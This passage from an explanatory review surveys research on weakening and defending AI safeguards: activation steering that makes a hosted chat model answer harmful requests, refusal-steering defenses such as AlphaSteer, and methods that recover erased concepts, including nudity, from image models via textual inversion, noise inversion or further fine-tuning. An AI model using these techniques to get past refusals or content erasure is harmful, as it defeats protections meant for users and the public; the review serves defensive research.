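This conflicts with the audit less than it seems to. Li and colleagues studied vectors made from contrasting answers. Some overlapped strongly with the refusal direction, and the overlap predicted large changes under attack. Korznikov and colleagues found smaller average effects from vectors with hardly any overlap. Refusals can probably be weakened either by a large overlap or by a strong disturbance in almost any direction. Korznikov and colleagues' steering was strong relative to the model's normal activations, but it didn't simply break the model. Llama's score on a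 general knowledge test fell by less than one percent, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. When people checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful, they agreed on 94.

The damage was also hard to predict from one request to the next. No single feature affected more than 35 of the 100 requests. For example, a feature that made the model answer a request about fraud was not much more likely than others to make it answer one about malware. An attacker can still combine several weak vectors into one that works on many more requests.

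### Goodfire's steering service

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, offered feature steering to the public. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the first version, released in September 2024. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a large collection of chats, and had Claude label each feature from examples of text that activated it. Users could chat with the model, see which features had contributed to a reply, and turn them up or down.

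When a user changed a feature, the software rebuilt the activation as

new activation = rebuilt from the changed features + ε

where ε is whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture in the original activation. Putting ε back left that part unchanged. The software also limited how far users could turn a feature, to the highest value recorded in a reference dataset or its negative.

Goodfire filtered out many harmful features before release. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* lists the categories removed from Ember, the later developer service: dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. The company also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and Goodfire considered each request. In February 2026 it announced, without giving a reason, that it had discontinued both the demonstration and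 the developer service.

Removing features with dangerous labels sensibly took away the most obvious means of misuse, but Korznikov and colleagues found that a harmless-looking feature still on offer could lead the hosted model to answer harmful requests. A list of blocked features cannot solve this on its own. Had Goodfire blocked every feature that led the model to answer at least one of the study's 100 harmful requests, it would have removed about 82 percent of the features tested, including many that customers would want for ordinary purposes. Testing more requests would probably have ruled out still more features.

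Testing every feature would also take a lot of work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders for Qwen3 models with up to about 65,000 features at a single place in the model. Checking each feature against 100 requests would take 6.5 million answers at one steering strength, and users can combine features. A small sample of requests would not be enough, because a feature's effect on one request is a poor guide to its effect on others.

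A filter on the output avoids much of this problem because it checks the answer, regardless of which combination of features produced it. But the filter must not treat a disclaimer at the start as a sign that the answer is safe. In the tests on Goodfire's service, the steered model sometimes began with a warning or called its answer fictional, then complied with the request anyway.

### Steering toward refusal

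Developers can also use steering to make a model safer. The obvious method is to add the refusal vector to every activation, but this also affects harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model resisted every attack in its tests, but the share of safe questions it answered in one set fell from 92 percent to 4 percent. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports that strengthening features linked to refusal made a model harder to attack but worse at general tasks, even when the input was safe.

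AlphaSteer calculates a different vector for each request. It replaces h with

h' = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix that turns one vector into another. The aim is for Δh to be almost zero when the request is harmless and close to the refusal vector when it is harmful.

Sheng and colleagues build Δ in two steps. They first collect activations from many harmless requests and find the directions in which these activations are nearly zero, known as the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. They then fit a second matrix that turns the projected activations of harmful requests into the refusal vector. Δ is the product of the two matrices.

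Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless requests. P sets the first two numbers to zero and keeps the third. A harmless request (5, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so the steering adds nothing. A harmful request (4, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), which the second matrix turns into the refusal vector. Real activations don't separate this cleanly, so the method treats directions in which harmless requests vary very little as if they did not vary at all.

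AlphaSteer was tested on three models against seven kinds of attack, using 100 harmful questions. The share of attacks resisted is 100% minus the attack success rate. The usefulness score averages results on safe questions, general instructions and two sets of math problems.

| Model | Attacks resisted: before | Attacks resisted: AlphaSteer | Usefulness: before | Usefulness: AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
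| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24.7% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 62.4 |

These are large gains with little downside. An earlier method, which adds the refusal vector only when an activation resembles those of harmful requests closely enough, scored zero on math with all three models because it misclassified the problems as harmful. With AlphaSteer, Llama still resisted one of the seven attacks only 63 percent of the time. AlphaSteer's protection also depends on harmful requests differing from the harmless examples in directions that P keeps, so an attacker might avoid the steering by making a harmful request resemble those examples closely enough. Sheng and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well AlphaSteer works on much larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

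Someone running an open-weight model can leave AlphaSteer out. They can also reverse the refusal vector and use the same method to suppress refusals, a risk that Sheng and colleagues acknowledge. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives the same warning about its own safety vectors and recommends checking the model's output with a separate safeguard. The provider of a hosted service can both steer the model and check its output, as long as customers cannot change the protective steering.

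## Does an image model still hold a concept that was erased from it?

Unlike a chatbot, which can refuse a request, an image model turns any prompt into a picture. A developer who wants it never to draw a certain subject has to put filters around the model or edit the model itself, which is called concept erasure. After churches have been erased, the prompt "a church" produces a picture of something else, and developers have usually taken that as proof that the erasure worked. Since 2023, several research groups have gotten models to produce pictures of erased subjects again without changing any of the models' weights.

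### How a prompt guides the picture

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each step, often over 50 steps. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end.

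At each step the program gets two predictions from the model, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and s is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model predicts noise of 0.2 for one of the numbers that make up the picture without a prompt, and 0.5 with the prompt "church". If s is 2, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.8. Applying this guidance to every number at every step turns the noise into a picture of a church.

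The words in a prompt influence the picture through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one matrix turns a word's vector into a key and another turns it into a value. The layer compares every region of the picture with the keys and passes the values of the best-matching words to that region. With "a church beside a lake", some regions receive mostly the value for "church" and others mostly the value for "lake".

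### Three ways to erase a concept

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) reverses the pull of a word. It starts from Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image generator used in nearly all of this research, and retrains it so that its prediction for the erased word matches this target:

target = ε(no prompt) − η × [ε(word) − ε(no prompt)]

The values on the right come from the original model, and η sets how strong the erasure is. If η is 1, the target in the example is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. When a user types "church" with s still at 2, the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 2 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.4 instead of 0.8, which moves the picture away from churches. A variant called ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u retrains other parts of the network.

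UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training. It replaces matrices in the cross-attention layers, choosing each new matrix W to minimize

Σ ‖Wc − W_old c\*‖² over the erased concepts + Σ ‖Wc − W_old c‖² over the concepts to keep

where c is a concept's vector and c\* is the vector of a substitute. If the substitute for "church" is "building", the first sum makes "church" produce what "building" used to produce. The second sum holds the other words in place. Because the expression is quadratic in W, a computer can solve for the best W directly.

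Receler leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trained modules to the cross-attention layers to cancel the concept's contribution. Someone running the model on their own computer could remove these modules.

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) groups erasure methods similarly and notes that their designers have given little attention to whether an erasure survives later fine-tuning.

### Learning a new word for an erased concept

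Textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits the vector for a new word to the user's sample pictures. A program adds noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise with a placeholder word in the prompt, and adjusts the placeholder's vector to make the prediction more accurate. After many repetitions it arrives at

v\* = the vector v that minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, v)‖²

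where ε is the noise the program added, z_t is the noisy picture at step t, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. In the account given by *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a test suite for erasers, the network's weights θ stay frozen throughout.

Suppose someone runs this program with photos of churches on a model that had churches erased. The new vector makes the model draw a church, even though the word "church" still doesn't. The ability to draw one can hardly have come from the vector, which has only 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model most of these studies use. The network that removes the noise has roughly 860 million weights. A vector that small can point to a kind of picture, but it can't contain the arches, windows and towers of hundreds of different churches. Those come from the weights, which the program never changed. The erasure must have cut the link between the word and the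 pictures and left most of the drawing ability in place.

This is not very surprising for UCE, since it edits only the network's cross-attention matrices.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran this test on all seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion. Besides ESD and UCE, these included Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the attention given to a concept, and Ablating Concepts, which retrains the concept's name to produce something similar or more general. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute, such as clowns or middle-aged people in place of the actors Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights unchanged and steer away from the concept while the image forms. Ordinary textual inversion failed against these last two, so Pham and colleagues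 had to adapt it.

They tested ten objects and the two actors, and ran an automated classifier on 500 generated pictures for each. The table shows the average share of pictures in which the classifier recognized the erased object or face.

| Erasure method | Objects: by name | Objects: learned vector | Faces: by name | Faces: learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.9% | not applicable | 90.9% | not applicable |
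| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

The learned vectors raised recognition of erased objects from 9.9 to 57.9 percent, averaged over the seven methods. For artists' styles, 50 people rated how well generated pictures matched real examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The vectors raised the average rating from 1.31 to 3.7, which was higher than the rating for the original model's pictures. Pham and colleagues also recovered nudity, which developers have strong reasons to keep out, from models edited to exclude it.

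Individual results varied a lot from the averages. With Forget-Me-Not, the classifier recognized parachutes in 93 percent of pictures after the search, but it never recognized a church or an English springer spaniel. Pham and colleagues examined some cases where the search failed and found that those models sometimes drew unrelated prompts badly too. This looks more like general damage than the removal of a single concept.

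Vectors learned on an erased model also worked in the original model, and users could place the recovered subject in new scenes. A textual inversion vector is therefore useful to someone who wants forbidden pictures. Finding such a vector requires the model's weights and some sample pictures, so a customer of a hosted service cannot do it unless the provider offers textual inversion as a feature.

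### Erasure trained against searches

Developers responded by making erasure methods search for inputs that bring the erased concept back. STEREO first looks for these inputs, then retrains the model so that they fail too. AdvUnlearn also trains against prompts found by an automated search, and RECE repeatedly finds vectors that would bring the concept back and solves for weights that block them.

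*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares STEREO and RECE with older methods on ten objects and three painters' styles. Two of the methods it tests try to destroy the model's ability to generate the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at generating the concept, then moves the original model's weights in the direction opposite to the change in the copy's weights.

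The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept in three tests, and how often it recognized unrelated concepts that the model should still draw. In the test labeled "picture begun by original", the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture.

| Erasure method | Concept's name | Learned vector | Picture begun by original | Unrelated concepts |
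|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

STEREO blocked textual inversion almost completely, but it badly damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. The classifier recognized those concepts in only 52.8 percent of the model's pictures, compared with 75 percent for UCE. The task vector method worked just as well against the learned vectors and did less damage, though a model treated with it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognizably. RECE preserved most of the model's other abilities but gave much weaker protection.

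Lu and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of erasure. Some methods make the model avoid a concept by redirecting the guidance from the prompt. Others make pictures of the concept less likely however the user asks, which also tends to make the model worse at drawing similar concepts. ESD-x, which retrains only the cross-attention layers, is about twice as easy to reverse as ESD-u, which fits this account. STEREO fits it less well, because it resisted learned vectors but still completed a fair number of pictures that the original model had begun.

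It isn't obvious how much damage to other concepts counts as a fault. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, whose style is related. Whatever the answer, current methods can't control this precisely.

Recovery rates also depend on how researchers run the search. Pham and colleagues used ESD-u for their objects and recovered 60 percent, while Lu and colleagues recovered 31.8 percent with a partly different list of concepts. So a low rate in one experiment is weak evidence that the next search will fail.

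### Searching the noise instead of the prompt

A diffusion model takes two inputs: text and the noise it starts from, which is ordinarily random. A technique called diffusion inversion runs the process backward from a finished picture to find starting noise that would lead to it.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. They gave each erased model a caption and searched for noise that would reproduce pictures of the erased concept, without changing the word vectors. For every combination of method and concept, they found noise from which the model closely rebuilt the pictures, with an average accuracy of at least 25 decibels. Twenty-five decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percent of the brightness range.

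Very strange noise might produce almost anything, so they also checked whether the noise was of an ordinary kind:

relative distance = (distance of the erased pictures' noise from random noise) / (distance of unrelated photos' noise from random noise)

The distances compare how probable the starting points are under the model's normal random process. A ratio of 1 means that pictures of the erased concept start from noise as ordinary as that of unrelated photos, and successful erasure should push the ratio far above 1. The highest ratio measured was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the original. Each picture tested also had at least ten different starting points, so a developer who blocked one would leave the others open.

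*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) leaves the prompt empty during both the search and the drawing, so it never uses the link between text and concept that most erasers cut. Inversion without a prompt is inaccurate because small errors grow from step to step, so TINA corrects its estimate repeatedly at each step before moving on.

TINA brought back erased concepts in models that had withstood searches through the prompt. After erasure with STEREO, a learned vector brought back the tench, a kind of fish, in 2 percent of pictures, while TINA brought it back in 72 percent. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 4 and 44 percent. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, the figures for Van Gogh's style were 44 and 70 percent, although a search for ordinary prompts had succeeded only 2 percent of the time. The style figures for learned vectors may be low partly because many of those vectors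 produced portraits of Van Gogh instead of pictures in his style.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasers hide visual knowledge without removing it. Their method is a much weaker threat than textual inversion, because whoever uses it must already have the picture and only gets back a copy. The method is useful for what it might reveal about the model, which depends on whether the model or the noise supplies the content.

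### Could a search find a picture the model never learned?

In principle, a search could hide the whole picture in the starting noise and use the network only to unpack it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise consists of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the final compressed picture, while a textual inversion vector has 768.

Rusanovsky and colleagues came across a hint of this. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and ran the search on the result with a model that had churches erased. When they put the squares of the rebuilt picture back in order, it still somewhat resembled a church, although a classifier no longer recognized one. They point out that the reconstruction was poor and the noise less ordinary than for the intact picture, so their measurements did detect the difference. They also define memory broadly, as the ability to generate an image,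 whether that ability comes from training or generalization.

In *TINA+* (August 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues applied their March method to an untrained network with random weights. The method "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60 percent of cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88 percent. Both rates are higher than the 44 percent they had reported for STEREO, so the March figures alone are weak evidence of what erased models retain.

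They traced the false successes to the size of the numbers. If z₀ is the compressed picture and D is the count of its numbers, the sum of the squares after t steps of added noise should be about

a_t × ‖z₀‖² + (1 − a_t) × D

where a_t falls from 1 for the clean picture toward 0 for pure noise. The sum should therefore end near D, or 16,384. In the random network it moved the wrong way and fell far below that. TINA+ penalizes such shortfalls and skips the first few backward steps, where the search is least stable.

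With these changes, recovery from the random network dropped to zero for Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. Recovery from erased models still averaged 66.8 percent for Van Gogh across eight erasers, and between 75 and 89.5 percent for four kinds of object. With STEREO, the most resistant eraser, the recovery rate was 46 percent for Van Gogh and between 66 and 80 percent for the objects.

This is a real improvement, but the control is easy to pass. The researchers designed the penalty after seeing how the random network failed. That network also can't draw fish, trees or faces, whereas a model trained on everything except Van Gogh could, and it might well rebuild one of his paintings from suitable noise. People use diffusion inversion to edit their own photographs, which the model has never seen, so a model can accurately reconstruct a picture that wasn't in its training data.

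A similar doubt applies to an experiment that combines erasure with activation steering. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features whose response to a concept had weakened after erasure. They then added the original model's values for a few dozen of these features to the erased model's activations. In the better of two setups for each case, cats returned in 62 to 81 percent of pictures with five of six erasure methods and in 10 percent with the sixth, ESD-u. Monet's style never returned, and Van Gogh's did so in at most 15 percent. Some of the recovered pictures showed only a texture or a part of the subject. Giving the same values to randomly chosen features usually did almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. But the values came from a model that could still draw the concept, and Shi and colleagues accept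 that adding them may have created the content instead of uncovering it.

The evidence for textual inversion is better. Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, one on all ten and the other without any zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the second model. They also tested the method on Stable Diffusion with four film characters. It worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in the training data, than for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, of whom the researchers found few pictures or none. Textual inversion didn't produce a good likeness of Spider-Man 2099, even though a vector could in principle have described him as a familiar Spider-Man in a different costume.

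These comparisons support the view that a learned vector mostly recovers what the model learned in training. But they show only a few sample pictures and no recovery rates, and neither includes an erased model. A full test would run the same search on two models, one trained on churches and then edited to erase them, and the other trained on the same data without the churches. Training a large image model twice is expensive, and developers erase concepts after training mainly to avoid that expense. However, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without a dangerous subject, so such comparisons are possible with moderately sized models.

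The source of a model's remaining ability to draw an erased concept matters a great deal when judging the eraser, but not to someone concerned only with which pictures the model can produce. Suppose a search recovers churches from an erased model 60 percent of the time. If the same search succeeds 10 percent of the time on a model trained without any pictures of churches, the eraser left most of the ability in place. If it succeeds 55 percent of the time, the eraser did nearly as well as removing every church from the training data, and most of the recovered churches come from a general ability to draw buildings.

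## What happens to erased concepts when users train an image model further?

Searching for an input vector or suitable starting noise doesn't change an erased model's weights. But many users train the model on their own pictures, which can change the weights that hold the erasure. DreamBooth retrains much of the network on a few photos of a subject, such as the user's dog, so that a rare word works as the subject's name. LoRA freezes the network and trains a small adapter. Custom Diffusion retrains only a small part of the network, mainly the layers that connect words to the picture.

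An erased concept may return after a user trains the model on unrelated pictures, which is a flaw in the erasure method. A user may also restore the concept deliberately by training on pictures of it, or train the model on a concept it never learned. These deliberate cases are harder to prevent because people use customization tools to add new subjects to a model from a few pictures.

### Training on harmless cartoons

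Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on cartoon-style pictures. Two of the datasets, Pokémon and Naruto, are popular enough to appear in software tutorials. They took a third from Danbooru, a site for user-drawn anime, as a borderline case. They checked all the pictures by hand to make sure none openly showed exposed body parts.

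They then prompted the model for nudity, either outright or through hints. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Modular LoRA is their proposed defense.

| Erasure and training method | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
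| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

SDD is an eraser similar to ESD. Without the defense, the erased models produced more nudity after training on any of the three datasets, with the largest increase after Danbooru. The effect also depends on the combination of training methods. In a separate test with ESD and Pokémon, using LoRA for both the erasure and the later training raised the share of unsafe pictures from 3.9 to 20 percent. With full fine-tuning for the erasure and LoRA only for the later training, the share barely changed, from 9.2 to 8.9 percent.

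Pictures generated during training showed that nudity came back before the cartoon style appeared. With LoRA in both stages, the final weights are

W' = W + ΔW_safe + ΔW_new

where W is the original model, ΔW_safe the erasure and ΔW_new the change learned from the cartoons. Kim and colleagues subtracted ΔW_new from the original model, which had nothing erased, and the result drew somewhat less nudity even when the prompt demanded it. The new adapter had apparently learned the opposite of the erasure along with the cartoon style.

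This makes sense because the training rewards the model for predicting the noise in pictures. The original weights did this well for all sorts of pictures, and erasure probably made them slightly worse at it. Undoing part of the erasure may then be a quick way to improve, even on a picture of Pikachu.

Kim and colleagues also trained FLUX.1, a newer model, on the Pokémon pictures. When prompts asked for an artist's signature, the share of generated pictures that had one rose from 3 to 25 percent, although the training pictures had none. FLUX.1's developer has not published how it suppresses unwanted content, so it's unclear exactly what the training undid.

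Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found larger effects when the training pictures were closer to the erased subject. They erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, a classifier recognized the erased celebrities in 14 percent of pictures before this training and 95 percent after it. The share rose from 0 to 69 percent with EraseDiff, another eraser, and from 4 to 39 percent with MACE, which combines direct edits with training. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

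Some models also drew erased objects that nobody had asked for. One, prompted for an airplane after further training, drew an erased car.

### Four photos of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* proposes erasure persistence as a third standard for judging erasers, alongside how well they suppress a concept and how well they preserve everything else. Persistence means that the concept stays suppressed after later training. The paper measures it by giving the model the same prompts before and after:

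rise = share of prompts that produce the concept after training − share before

The researchers erased nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then trained each erased model on four photos of one dog, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion in turn. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test prompts that produced nudity. A rise near zero means the erasure persisted.

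| Erasure method | Before training | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 83 | 70 | 81 |
| SPM | 44 | 58 | 52 | 60 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 | 30 | 25 | 17 |
| ResAlign | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

SPM erases concepts with a very small adapter, and Co-Erasing learns from pictures of a concept as well as its name. ResAlign and the paper's own method, SHACE, are designed to keep concepts erased after later training.

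The training method made little difference on average. Across the first five erasers, the mean rate for nudity rose from 34 percent to 55 with DreamBooth, 51 with LoRA and 50 with Custom Diffusion. For guns it rose from 12 percent to between 18 and 20, and for Van Gogh's style from 16 percent to between 21 and 23. UCE, which had held up well with celebrities, roughly doubled its rate for nudity, so an eraser's results with one concept are a poor guide to its results with another.

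Prompts found by an automated search revealed damage to the erasure that ordinary prompts did not. Such prompts produced nudity 12 percent of the time after erasure with Co-Erasing, and 77 percent of the time after subsequent DreamBooth training on the dog.

The nudity rates need careful interpretation because the detector's categories included bare feet, armpits and bellies. The rates for guns and Van Gogh on ordinary prompts are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a rise from 0 to 6 percent would be three pictures. The large rises are still convincing, but small differences between two erasure methods are not.

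### Attention heads that stay close to the original

The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads. Each cross-attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. When a user trains the model, some heads change a lot and others hardly at all.

To find the stable ones, the researchers trained the original model on five everyday subjects and compared each head's output before and after:

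similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU₁‖² / r

U₀ and U₁ hold the r main directions of the head's output before and after training, and the bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. The strength of a head's output also had to stay about the same.

They then trained erased models further and measured how far each head's output was from that of the original, unerased model. With every eraser they used, the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original than 30 random heads or the 30 least stable. They conclude that these heads readily move back toward their original behavior, so an erasure that relies on them won't last. But they report only distances measured after the further training, so a head could be close to the original because it moved back or because the erasure had barely changed it.

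SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure) freezes the 30 stable heads during erasure by setting their gradients to zero, which forces the erasure into other parts of the network. After DreamBooth training on the dog, prompts for guns succeeded 6 percent of the time with SHACE and 34 percent of the time with the same method without frozen heads. Freezing the stable heads during ESD lowered the success rate from 24 to 10 percent.

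The dog was one of the five subjects used to choose the heads, which might have favored SHACE. However, SHACE's rate was only 4 percent after training on a person or a vase, or with two methods that were not used to choose the heads. The rate stayed at or below 8 percent when the researchers trained on the dog three times as long.

Freezing some heads clearly makes an erasure last longer, but which heads are frozen may matter much less. Freezing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable kept the rate for guns at 4 percent. Freezing the stable heads worked better only against prompts found by automated search, which succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random heads and 38 percent for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before the dog training, when the rates were 10, 34 and 28 percent.

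### A separate adapter and simulated training

Modular LoRA avoids the problem by keeping the erasure out of the user's training. The developer stores the erasure as a LoRA adapter and detaches it while the user trains a second adapter on the original model. The program adds both when it generates pictures:

W* = W + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_new

The star in ΔW*_new marks the adapter as trained without the erasure in place, so it should not learn to reverse the erasure. In Kim and colleagues' tests, nudity after the cartoon training averaged 6.1 percent with ESD, compared with 17.1 percent for ordinary LoRA, and 1.8 percent with SDD, compared with 29.1 percent.

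The defense was weaker in other tests. On general prompts for harmful content, 48.7 percent of pictures still counted as inappropriate, compared with 66.6 percent for ordinary LoRA. After DreamBooth training on five photos of sneakers, 32 percent of pictures were harmful with the defense and 62 percent without it. All of this training used harmless pictures.

Anyone who holds the files can bypass Modular LoRA by leaving out the safety adapter. It therefore suits a hosted service, where the provider attaches the adapter on its own machines, or a user who wants the protection.

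ResAlign builds the protection into the weights. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, simulate the user's training during the erasure, much as Booster and TAR do for language models. They look for weights θ that minimize

L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

Here L_harm is low when the model is bad at drawing the unwanted content, and R measures how far its predictions on other prompts differ from the original model's. θ_FT is the weights after the simulated training, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The last term measures how much of the erasure the simulated training undoes. Suppose two erased models both produce nudity 1 percent of the time, but one would reach 20 percent after training and the other 5 percent. ResAlign's objective favors the second model, while an ordinary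 erasure objective does not distinguish between them.

Calculating how each weight affects the outcome of a long training run would take far too much memory. Li and colleagues therefore treat the trained model as the solution to a simpler problem:

θ_FT = the weights θ' that minimize L_FT(θ') + ‖θ' − θ‖² / 2γ

L_FT is the loss on the user's pictures. The second term keeps θ' near the starting point, and γ sets how strictly. With this approximation, they need only the end point of the simulated run, not every step. They also randomly switch the simulation between full fine-tuning and LoRA and vary the length and speed of training, so that the model becomes resistant to more than one recipe.

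Given prompts for sexual content, the original model produced nudity 36 percent of the time. Further training on ordinary pictures of characters and art styles raised the rate from 6.8 to 22.1 percent for ESD, from 1.8 to 29.8 percent for AdvUnlearn, an eraser trained to resist hostile prompts, and from 0.1 to 6.9 percent for ResAlign. ResAlign's rate stayed at or below 0.5 percent in four tests with methods for personalizing a model, including DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, and the models learned their new subjects nearly as well as the original did.

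The dog experiments are a useful outside check on ResAlign because rival researchers ran them. ResAlign's nudity rate started higher in these experiments, at 12 percent, but no training method raised it by more than 2 percentage points. ResAlign did worse with guns, where the success rate of prompts found by automated search rose from 36 to 56 percent after DreamBooth training.

A user can't leave out ResAlign or SHACE, because neither is a separate component. The user would have to train against the erasure or start from another model. Starting from another model is easy with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, because their original weights are public. These defenses therefore matter most for models that developers release only in erased form.

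### Training on pictures of the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) deliberately tried to bring erased concepts back. They used ESD or UCE to erase ten objects, including churches and parachutes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then retrained the models either with DreamBooth on a few pictures of the object or with a procedure that runs ESD in reverse. An image classifier recognized the objects in the following shares of pictures.

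| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

In the one case that was timed, retraining took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Five painters' styles also returned, though those scores are harder to trust. The score for Caravaggio's style rose to 0.971 after erasure with ESD and retraining with DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 for the original model. So large a difference seems more likely to reflect a quirk of the measure than a better imitation.

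Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing it, but their experiment shows only that the concept is easy to restore. DreamBooth can add subjects that were absent from a model's training data, so some of the recovered ability may have come from the new pictures. The formula for reversed ESD also appears to take its training target from the original model, which could still generate the concept. Pham and colleagues' results with textual inversion are better evidence that the concept remained after erasure.

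Slowing this kind of relearning has proved difficult. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents an erasure method designed to slow it. When the researchers retrained the erased models with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, the models produced pictures that closely resembled the original model's, and the new method was about as vulnerable as older ones.

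Further training can also bring back an erased concept when only some of the training images show it. Li and colleagues added explicit images to otherwise harmless training sets. Once these images made up a fifth of the data, models treated with most of the older erasure methods produced nudity almost as often as the original model. ResAlign's rate also rose but stayed much lower. Li and colleagues argue that perfect resistance may be impossible, because someone can always teach the model the erased concept from scratch, as if it were a new subject. *Erased but Recoverable* likewise offers no guarantee that SHACE will withstand training on the erased concept.

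IMMA addresses deliberate retraining directly. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, look for weights from which a particular concept is hard to learn. They choose the model's weights θ to maximize

L(θ, φ*), where φ* is the φ that minimizes L(θ, φ)

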